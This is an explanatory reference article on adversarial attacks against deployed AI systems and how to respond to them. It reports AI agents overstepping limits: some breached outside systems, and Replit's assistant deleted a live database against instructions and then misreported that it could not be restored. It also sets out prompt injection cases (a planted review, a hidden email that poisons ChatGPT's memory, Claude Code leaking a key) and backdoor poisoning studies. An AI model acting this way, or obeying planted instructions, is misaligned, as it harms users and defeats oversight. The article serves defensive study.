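# Adversarial attacks on deployed AI systems: incidents, responses and robustness audits

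## What is an adversarial attack on an AI system, and when does it become an incident?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave, leak information or stop working. The attack usually comes through material that the system learns from or processes, such as a photograph, a web page, a customer's message or training examples. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on spam filters in 2004 and, from 2013, on neural networks that classify images. Targets now include chatbots, face-recognition services, malware detectors and software that answers its owner's email.

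The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition influenced the EU's AI Act. An AI system includes the model, which is the trained mathematical object at its centre, and the data, software, tools and permissions around it. An attacker may target any of these parts. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, for instance by sending an email or running a program. A system's provider is the organisation that develops and supplies it, and its deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a bank that runs a chatbot supplied by a software company.

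Intent separates an attack from an error. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses an international security standard's definition of an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain unauthorised access to it or use of it, so a failed attempt is still an attack. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) presents a reporting form for AI security incidents that includes a question about intent, with two sample answers that show the difference. In one, somebody altered a sample until it passed an AI security check. In the other, a user received a wrong output because they did not know that the system had not been trained on a particular disease. An observer who saw only the outputs might not be able to tell which case was the attack.

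Using AI to attack someone else is different from attacking an AI system. When a fraudster clones a voice to trick a victim into sending money, the cloning tool may work as designed, and the target is a person. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, call this misuse. They distinguish it from failure, where a system does something harmful contrary to its task, and from security cases, where an attacker exploits the system itself, but warn that the three can overlap. Pustozerova and colleagues also set aside recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents were the intruders rather than the targets, having gone beyond their intended limits and got into outside systems.

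### The main classes of attack

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It treats predictive systems, which classify or forecast, separately from generative systems, which produce text or images. It excludes accidental flaws, such as ordinary inaccuracy, and conventional break-ins to the computers that run a model.

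Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers have done this by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Fraudsters do it too. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify people's identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. Some people wore masks, others held up pictures of someone else, and others used AI-generated deepfakes.

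Poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from or stores, so that it later misbehaves. A spammer might get ordinary business emails labelled "spam" into a filter's training data, and the filter would throw away legitimate mail. In a subtler variant, the attacker plants a backdoor, so that the model works normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose. NIST's taxonomy places poisoning in the training stage, but security researchers now also use the term "memory poisoning" for attacks that corrupt what an agent keeps from one task to the next.

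In a privacy attack, the attacker extracts information that the system should not reveal. For example, someone who queries a hospital's model may be able to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, which could itself reveal a diagnosis. In other privacy attacks, the attacker tries to copy the model.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. For example, an attacker can get a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse by replacing a forbidden word with a picture of the word made from keyboard characters. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in content that the system reads while working for someone else, such as an email that an assistant will summarise for its recipient.

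A supply-chain attack reaches an AI system through an outside component. For example, a company might download a free pre-trained model to which someone has already added malicious code.

These classes can overlap. A poisoned dataset that a developer downloads in good faith belongs to two of them. The damage an attack can do is also hard to predict from its class. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under four kinds of violation: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, exposing private information, and bypassing the provider's restrictions on harmful uses.

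### Threat models

A claim that a system resists attack means little without a description of the attacker. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and access.

An attacker's goals correspond to the violations just listed. Access ranges from control of the training data, the model or its source code to only being able to send queries and read the answers. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and has to probe from outside. Grey-box attackers fall somewhere between. Even so, recent black-box methods can typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Testers still study the white-box case because it shows how a system performs against the strongest attacker. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, are a similarly hard test.

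Real attackers often use much cruder methods than mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. The sample would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have marked it as uncertain. Pustozerova and colleagues report more generally that attackers overwhelmingly choose cheap, reliable methods such as phishing and stolen credentials over sophisticated attacks tuned to a model. A deployer who plans only for the mathematically strongest attacks may therefore be unprepared for the more likely ones.

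### One chatbot, from flaw to harm

Suppose a furniture shop runs a support chatbot. It reads product reviews to answer questions, looks up orders, and can send email.

Since its launch, the chatbot has been unable to reliably tell the shop's instructions from sentences in a review, and nobody has noticed. This flaw is a *vulnerability*, meaning that an attacker could exploit it, whether or not anyone has.

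Suppose someone posts a lamp review that ends with an instruction for any chatbot reading it to email the current customer's name, address and order history to an outside account. Posting the review is an *attack*, called an indirect prompt injection, even if no customer ever asks about the lamp.

When a customer does ask, the chatbot reads the review, gathers her details and puts the email in the outgoing queue, which is stuck that morning. An employee clearing the queue sees the odd address and deletes the message. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

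A week later the queue is running normally, and the chatbot sends the stranger the details of forty customers. This is now an *incident*, an event in which an AI system led to harm.

Bieringer and colleagues stress that one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and that one incident can depend on several vulnerabilities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether a recurring failure, or one failure that harms many people, counts as one incident or many. Atherton and McGregor would probably enter the forty leaks as a single campaign, and add a separate record only if one customer's case had, for example, its own documented date and consequences.

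### Two definitions of an incident

The chatbot's near miss is also where the two best-known definitions part company.

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm must be of one of four kinds: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes intentional misuse, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, so an attack on a business can qualify. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is an AI *hazard*.

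For the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, Atherton and McGregor define an incident as any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The editors record public allegations without ruling on every fact. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so a built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not qualify. A risk without an event is an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explained this category after submissions that did not meet the incident criteria had piled up in the review queue.

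Applied to the furniture shop, the definitions give roughly these results:

| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher publishes the flaw; nobody exploits it | Hazard, if harm is plausible | Issue |
| The chatbot's own filter blocks the email | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not an incident |
| An employee deletes the email from the queue | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
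| Forty customers' details reach the stranger | Incident | Incident |
| An attacker takes the chatbot offline for an hour | Incident only if a listed harm follows | Outside scope unless someone documents consequential harm |

Counting only OECD incidents therefore misses every attack that failed, however narrowly. The database includes some of these failed attacks, but leaves out demonstrations that harmed no one and attacks that built-in defences stopped. It also depends on publicity, so an attack may never appear if the company quietly fixes the flaw.

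Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include them in their working definition and note that there was no consensus as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues found the same split, with most policy-oriented definitions requiring that harm has already happened. Laws that oblige companies to report incidents generally define narrower categories. There is a good case for counting near misses when they involve attacks, because an attacker who fails can return with a better attempt.

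### Safety reports and security reports

Safety reporting is meant to protect people from a system. A hospital that reports a wrong diagnosis by its software, for example, has to establish which patients were harmed, how badly, and what went wrong in the model or its use. Security, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain, protects the system from malicious outsiders. Traditional security reporting assumes that an attacker exploits a vulnerability and that the operator is the victim.

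The furniture shop needs both kinds. The stranger wronged the shop and, through its chatbot, forty customers. A report about the customers alone would establish the harm but do almost nothing to help other shops defend themselves. They would want to know where the attacker planted the text, what access this took, and which safeguards failed. The remedy also differs, because developers who fix the cause of an accident can expect fewer repeats, whereas an attacker can study a fix and look for a way around it.

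The OECD's reporting scheme focuses heavily on safety. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 items. Seven are compulsory, including the severity and type of harm, and the optional ones include a list of affected groups. A reporter can tick "intentional misuse" or describe a wrongful use, but no item is devoted to the attacker's identity or access. Bieringer and colleagues use the OECD's list of harms and add a security condition. The event must also affect the system's confidentiality (the secrecy of its information), integrity (the accuracy of its behaviour) or availability (whether it can be used when needed). Since these can fail by accident, their form has a separate field for evidence of an attacker's intent, which half of the twelve practitioners they first consulted had asked for. Another field records who could reach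 the data, the model and its inputs. They leave the identification of attackers to future work, and in practice asking who attacked often means asking what the attacker could reach and what they were after.

### From logs to accountability

Robustness is how well a system keeps working correctly under attack or other disturbance. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no general mathematical proofs of security, and that most defences are adopted because they appear to work. Testers therefore check robustness by attacking the system. A red team is a group of people, or software, that does this with permission. Red teams commonly report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches their goal. The two rates can differ greatly. If a red team makes ten attempts on each of ten tasks and succeeds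 once on three of them, the rate is 3% per attempt and 30% per task.

A log is the record a system automatically keeps of what it received, did and produced. An incident report is an account that someone writes for others, drawing partly on logs. An audit is a documented assessment of a system or organisation against stated criteria. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

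Logs provide evidence for incident reports, and auditors can use both, along with robustness measurements, to judge whether a provider or deployer took adequate care. The organisation is held accountable only if someone with authority over it receives the findings, demands an explanation and can act on the answer.

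## How does an attack make a deployed AI system fail?

For an attack on a deployed AI system to succeed, the model usually has to produce an output that suits the attacker, and then software or a person has to act on it. Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection are three ways to produce such an output. The second step depends mostly on what the deployer has connected to the model.

### Evasion: small changes that add up

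A linear classifier is the easiest case to follow. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results, and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose such a classifier checks photographs of 100 by 100 pixels, and its 10,000 features are the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that every weight is +0.02 or −0.02, and that one photograph scores +1.5, so the classifier accepts it.

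An attacker who wants the photograph rejected changes the brightness of every pixel by 0.01, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. One such change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002, which would rarely affect the decision. Ten thousand of them lower it by 2, from +1.5 to −0.5, and the classifier rejects the photograph. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so a change of 0.01 is between two and three levels, and few people would notice it.

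*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that the score changes by the step size times the average size of a weight times the number of features. The step size determines how visible the change to the input is, and it need not grow with the number of features. With 100 features instead of 10,000, the same attack would have lowered the score by only 0.02.

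Random noise of the same size has much less effect because most of the changes cancel out. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieved. So a classifier can label grainy photographs accurately and still fail against someone who knows the signs of its weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They changed each pixel by 0.25, which is easy to see, though a person could still read the digits.

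A deep network passes the input through many layers with non-linear steps between them, so its weights don't directly show how each pixel affects the output. An attacker with full access can compute the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error. The attacker then changes every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph, using steps about as small as an 8-bit image can record. With a larger step of 0.25 on handwritten digits, another deep network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

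They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. The attack in the worked example also works on deep networks, but this explanation of why it works may not apply to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks' behavior close to a given image and found significantly more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the theory assumes. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that image models rely on features that do not match human perception.

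Attackers who can only send queries can't compute the gradient directly, but they can estimate it. If the service returns a confidence score, they change the input slightly, see how the score changes, and repeat. If it returns only a label, they can search along the boundary where the label changes for a point close to the original input.

Attackers can also build a copy of the model, attack the copy, and use the result against the original. This often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a case from 2019 in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Security researchers noticed that an email filter from the company Proofpoint left its scores in the header of each message. They sent many emails through the filter, trained their own model on the scores, and used it to find which words raised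 or lowered a score. They then wrote malicious emails that the real filter let through.

Outside image recognition, an attacker can rarely change everything. A malicious program, for example, still has to run after the changes. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, tested a model designed to detect the web traffic malware uses to contact its operators. Its researchers removed header fields that such traffic does not normally need. The malware still worked, and according to MITRE the model then classed the traffic as harmless with more than 80% confidence.

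Developers can train a model on attacked examples with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. In the 2014 experiments, this cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The model was still overconfident when it failed, with an average confidence of 81.4%, and these results apply only to the one quick attack tested. Vassilev and colleagues add that adversarial training takes a lot of computing and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

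### The fraud against a Chinese tax authority

ATLAS also describes a large-scale fraud in which criminals attacked a face recognition system. According to MITRE, two people in China bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market and used them to register accounts in the local government's tax system. They bought cheap customised phones and obtained modified versions of Android and a virtual-camera app, which supplies a stored video to other apps as if the phone were filming it. They used another program to turn the photographs into videos with effects such as blinking. During the tax system's face check, the phone supplied the video, and the system accepted it. The pair then sent invoices to supposed clients of a shell company.

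Press reports based on prosecutors' statements support this account. In March 2021, South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* relayed a Xinhua Daily Telegraph report that drew on prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou District. The faces in the videos nodded, shook, blinked and opened their mouths. A suspect explained that the phone's camera never started during the check and that the system received the prepared video instead. The prosecutors had charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018.

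In a leaflet promoting ATLAS, MITRE (2023) put the losses at over $77 million, and the ATLAS entry describes the pair as fraudulently "collecting" $77 million. Prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, then about $76.2 million. The $77 million is probably the same sum at a slightly different exchange rate. The tax at stake on an invoice and the price of a fake one are both only a fraction of its face value. If the $77 million is the invoices' face value, it measures the size of the scheme, and these accounts don't show how much the public lost or the criminals made.

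Press coverage also raises doubts about who did what. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper report on a briefing by the same prosecutors, describes what appears to be the same case. It says the people who beat the face check did so for the invoice fraudsters. They had also helped others get past checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping, and were held criminally liable for offences involving personal data. If the two reports concern the same people, the tax office was one of several targets, and ATLAS has merged the fraudsters with the people who beat the face check for them.

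The system failed to establish that a live person was in front of a real camera. The face-matching model itself may not have made a mistake, since the video showed the face of the person whose identity the fraudsters were using, and they wanted it to match. Training the model to resist tiny changes to pixels would not have helped, but verifying that the video came from the phone's camera might have.

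Vassilev and colleagues relate that a New Jersey man used wigs to evade face recognition at ID.me, an American identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. MITRE reports more precisely that he obtained fake driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs, then uploaded selfies. The service correctly matched each selfie to the photograph on the licence, and some of his claims went ahead because the licence was false.

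Criminals and testers have kept using the approach from the Shanghai case. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get past a financial platform's check. He entered 23 accounts, stole 15,996 yuan (a little over $2,000) and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that a red team at the biometrics company iProov passed a remote identity check in a test environment by combining face-swapping with virtual-camera software.

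### Poisoning: from training data to stored memory

Training fits a model's outputs to examples, so anyone who can supply examples has some influence over the outputs. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, learned from its conversations. MITRE records that users coordinated to send it racist and offensive messages, partly by using a function that made it repeat whatever they typed. Tay soon used similar language with people who had done nothing to prompt it, and Microsoft withdrew the chatbot within 24 hours.

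A backdoor is much harder to find than the failure of Tay, which everyone could see. The backdoor's trigger might be an unusual phrase, and testers who do not know it will probably never type it, so the model will pass their tests.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text an attacker would need to plant. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Language models learn to predict the next token, so from these documents they learned to follow the trigger with gibberish.

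The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They regarded a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. The trigger produced rises of more than 200, while the models wrote normally without it.

In this experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise both the smallest models and the largest, which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because developers train them on more text. One likely reason the number of documents needed did not grow with model size is that large models need fewer examples to learn a pattern.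 Ordinary documents also hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them would do little to make the model unlearn it.

In fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. These examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

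*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that these backdoors only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than stealing data, and that the models were far smaller than the leading ones. The backdoor result makes it more plausible that someone could poison a leading model, but 250 documents may not be enough to teach it a complicated way to steal data.

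*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to a practical attack. Its experiments planted backdoors in the initial training data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which later had to write commands for a computer to run. In one test, a rare trigger appeared at a random place in the prompt. The largest model produced the attacker's chosen output in 1.1% of attempts after initial training, 16.2% after a first round of fine-tuning, and 12.5% after the last round. Fine-tuning, which was supposed to make the model a better assistant, had made the backdoor more effective. On a standard set of ordinary prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced that output.

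The poisoned share in these experiments was 0.1%, about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly's largest model. The two results together therefore do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. A reasonable reading is that a few hundred documents can plant a crude backdoor in a medium-sized model, and that the number needed for a more useful one is still unknown. The attacker must also get the documents into the training set. Much of the training text comes from the public web, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which someone with little money could have controlled a fraction of the public datasets that developers use.

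Attackers can also plant instructions in an AI agent's stored memory. Many assistants save notes about their users and add them to later conversations. In a demonstration catalogued by MITRE, researchers sent an email to an inbox connected to ChatGPT and hid instructions in it using white text on a white background or a tiny font. When ChatGPT processed the email, it followed the instructions and changed its memories to include orders to save sensitive information from the user's conversations and carry out the attackers' tasks later. ChatGPT then collected material from the mailbox and sent it out by opening web addresses that the researchers controlled.

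The attack does not change the model, so the developer has nothing to retrain. The user can remove the poison by deleting the memory, but only if they know it is there. Deleting the original email would not help, since the instructions are now stored in the assistant's own notes. The demonstration involves two classes of attack, because the researchers used indirect prompt injection to plant the poisoned memory.

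### Prompt injection: instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. For the furniture shop's chatbot, that sequence contains the shop's instructions, the customer's question, and any reviews the chatbot has fetched, including the one that ends with the attacker's instruction. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, an account of a 2026 report by the software-security foundation OWASP, calls this shared sequence the root cause of prompt injection, because there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

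Developers place markers between the parts and train models to give the deployer's instructions priority. But the markers are only more tokens, and the priority is a tendency the model learned from examples, not a rule enforced by ordinary software. If the lamp review resembles a legitimate instruction closely enough, the model may follow it.

Database programmers faced a comparable problem when attackers typed commands into forms that asked for a name or address. They largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never interprets a surname as a command. The same separation is hard to achieve with a language model because people want it to find instructions in ordinary text. Someone who asks an assistant to "deal with the requests in this email" wants it to treat part of the email as instructions.

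The usual first defence is a filter that checks the model's input or output for suspicious text. Filters stop crude and familiar attacks and make attackers work harder. They cannot stop every attack, partly because malicious instructions have no fixed wording. An attacker can translate them, spread them over several sentences, or make them look like routine office procedure. Harmless text also contains instructions. A genuine review might advise customers to email the shop if their lamp arrives cracked, and a filter strict enough to remove every such sentence would remove much of what makes reviews useful.

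Many filters are themselves trained classifiers, so attackers can try to evade them too, as the Proofpoint researchers did. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a model that resists them, so adding a filter to detect them may only shift the difficulty to building that filter.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a filter stops 99% of malicious reviews and each attempt is independent, an attacker who posts 100 different versions has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a shop could block someone who posts a hundred strange reviews. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who varies the reviews at random.

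In June 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published a case in which they disguised both the instructions to an AI agent and the agent's output. They tested a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that runs automatically on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to MITRE, they placed instructions in GitHub content of the kind that outsiders can post, and presented the task as a compliance review. The agent read the secret key that it used to access Anthropic's service. The researchers had also instructed it to leave off the key's usual opening characters, so GitHub's scanner, which looks for exposed keys by their standard format, missed the key. The researchers then put the characters back. Six days after Microsoft reported the flaw, Anthropic stopped the agent's file-reading tool from opening the sensitive files. The agent might still follow a similar instruction, but it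 could no longer get the key that way.

### From a fooled model to a failed system

Fooling a model produces only a bad output, such as text, a label or a number. The system fails when it uses that output in a harmful way, as happened with MathGPT, a small web application that answered mathematics questions by having the language model GPT-3 write a short program and then running it. In January 2023 a user got the model to write a program that displayed the server's settings, including the secret key the application used to pay for GPT-3. Another program ran forever and made the application stop responding. Both programs were harmless until the application ran them, and the first exposed the key because it ran on a server where it could access the key.

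The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together expose an AI system to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A single injected prompt can make an agent with all three steal data, according to Help Net Security. The furniture shop's chatbot has access to private order records, reads reviews that could contain an attacker's instructions, and can send data out by email. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, depended on the same combination.

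A deployer can easily overlook one of these properties, the ability to send data out, because opening a web page doesn't seem like sending a message. In the attack on ChatGPT's memory, opening web pages was enough to leak text. Each address that ChatGPT requested stood for a particular character at a particular position, and the researchers pieced the stolen text together from the requests that reached their server. The requests came from OpenAI's computers, so a company watching its own network for leaks would not have seen them. In the Claude Code case, Microsoft listed several other ways data might get out, including through the activity logs.

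The trifecta also leaves out serious harm that an agent can do without sending information out, such as deleting records or making payments. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, and then wrongly reported that nobody could restore it. No attacker was involved, but one who had injected a prompt could have used the same permissions, which is why the OWASP report argues that safety and security teams should handle such agents together.

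### Assuming that the model will be fooled

Many security specialists conclude that a deployer should assume an attacker will sooner or later fool the model, and should limit what the model can do when that happens. An attacker can keep rewriting an injected instruction to influence how the model interprets it, but a few lines of ordinary code determine which addresses the email tool accepts. If that code permits only the address on the customer's account, no wording in a lamp review can make the tool send email anywhere else.

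The furniture shop could restrict its chatbot in several ways:

| Restriction | What the planted review could still cause | What the shop would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The email tool sends only to the address on the customer's account | A misleading email to the customer herself | Sending a gift receipt to a friend |
| The order tool opens only an order whose number the customer has typed | A leak of that one order | Answers to "what did I buy last spring?" |
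| One chatbot reads reviews and a separate one handles orders | False statements about lamps | Advice that draws on both reviews and past purchases |
| An employee approves each email | A leak that the employee fails to notice | Immediate replies, and the employee's time |

The first restriction would have prevented the leak of forty customers' details with almost no downside. Many such restrictions probably have as little downside, because deployers often grant permissions that the task does not need. For example, MathGPT let a program written by a language model read its secret key, although the task did not require it.

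Removing part of the risky combination sacrifices much more when the product depends on all of it. An assistant that answers someone's email has to read messages from strangers, look things up in private files, and send replies, and it can't do the job without all three. Meta's published guideline, the "Agents Rule of Two", allows an agent working without human approval to have two of Willison's three properties. An agent with all three needs a person to check what it does.

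That check takes time. If the assistant drafts 300 replies a day and each takes 20 seconds to read, its owner spends 100 minutes a day approving them. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless drafts is also likely to stop reading carefully and miss a harmful one. Products therefore tend to offer a way to switch the checks off. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports on a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, without verifying that the click was real. Another browser extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold Security, which published the flaw, rated it high severity by default but critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, because the reading then happened silently.

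Restrictions can also have bugs. In the Claude Code case, the developers had isolated the tool that runs commands but not the tool that reads files, which the researchers exploited. Cursor, another coding agent, could run commands on an approved list without asking. Help Net Security describes a flaw that let an attacker change the agent's environment so that a command on the list ran the attacker's code. The list made the attack easier because Cursor approved the command automatically. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's own output could redefine the boundary meant to contain the agent.

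These failures weaken the case for relying on restrictions alone, but gaps in restrictions are easier to fix and test. Anthropic could close the gap in its file-reading tool within a week, and a programmer can check whether a given file is now out of reach, whereas nobody can test every sentence an attacker might write. Filters and better training are still worth using alongside restrictions because they leave fewer attacks for the restrictions to stop. They are also the only protection against harm an agent can do within its permitted tasks, such as when a chatbot recommends an unsafe lamp because it followed instructions in a planted review.

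## What happened in the attacks on Meta's support assistant and on Cline?

In the first half of 2026, outsiders exploited two AI systems whose deployers had given them more power than the checks on them could control. Attackers used Meta's support assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Cline, a maker of AI coding software, had a bot that sorted bug reports, and an attacker could exploit it to reach the key the company used to publish its product.

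### What Meta's assistant could do

Meta announced the assistant in December 2025. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), the company promised faster and simpler account recovery for people locked out of Facebook or Instagram. In March 2026 Meta extended the assistant to all accounts on both services. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the attack, reports that the assistant could by then reset passwords and do other account maintenance.

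People locked out of an account have often lost access to their email address too, so a recovery service that never accepts a new address would fail many of them. But a thief would make the same request, so the service has to distinguish owners from thieves. Meta appears to have relied partly on location. When it announced the assistant, it said its systems had become better at recognising a user's usual device and familiar places.

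Meta had already warned investors about attacks on AI agents. Its annual report of 29 January 2026 mentioned prompt injection as something that might happen, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares companies' filings with recorded AI incidents.

### How attackers took over Instagram accounts

Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker first used a VPN, a service that disguises where a computer is, to appear near the target's home town. They asked for a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker reset the password. In a message that 404 Media quotes, the attacker wrote "Just link my new email address", gave the target's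 username and promised to send the code.

Meta sometimes also asked for a selfie. Attackers used AI to get past that check, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026). If so, these cases also involved evasion, much like the fraud against the Chinese tax authority.

Meta explained the cause in letters to state attorneys general. The copy sent to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), blames "a bug in a separate code path". The system should have rejected any request in which the address supplied differed from the one on the account, but it sent the password reset link to the supplied address instead. Meta maintains that the support tool itself worked as intended.

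### Was the model at fault?

Experts described the attack to Reuters as prompt injection (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified, because Meta had connected its chatbot to a process that could take over an account in one step. The quoted message supports his view, since it contains no disguised command or attempt to override Meta's instructions. A genuine account owner with a new email address could have typed the same words.

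The missing address check was probably the decisive fault in the Meta attack, and a model better at resisting manipulation would have made little difference. If Meta's account of the bug is right, an ordinary web form in place of the chatbot would also have sent the reset link to the attacker. With a working check, no wording could have got the assistant to send the attacker the link.

Meta's claim that the tool worked properly isn't very reassuring, because the assistant's permissions are part of the system too, and Meta decided to let it start password resets. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". A human employee might have become suspicious after several requests to move short, valuable usernames to new addresses, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed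 out to Krebs on Security that people fall for such requests too.

### Who was harmed, and how many accounts were involved?

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. Meta dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. According to MacRumors, 404 Media reported that hackers had known of the method since March. Either they did not use it for several weeks, or Meta's count omits the earliest cases.

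Meta counted accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, had their password reset through the tool, and had probably been entered by an outsider. The total may include some accounts whose rightful owners reset the password themselves, so in that respect it is an upper bound.

It is also unclear where the 20,225 people live. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places them all in the United States, but the Maine form only requires a total. Meta counted 30 people in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 1% of the US population. That rate would mean roughly 6,700 victims nationwide. Either the total includes people in other countries, or the attackers concentrated on other states, perhaps because those states have more of the valuable accounts.

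The best-known accounts that hackers took over that weekend belonged to the Obama White House, the beauty retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The Obama account had not posted since 2017, and the hackers used it to publish a pro-Iranian image. Meta confirmed that hack without explaining how it had happened. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called claims that hackers had used the flaw against world leaders "totally false". It isn't clear whether he meant to include a former president's old account. The evidence that hackers used the flaw on the Obama account is mainly the timing and the hackers' own posts.

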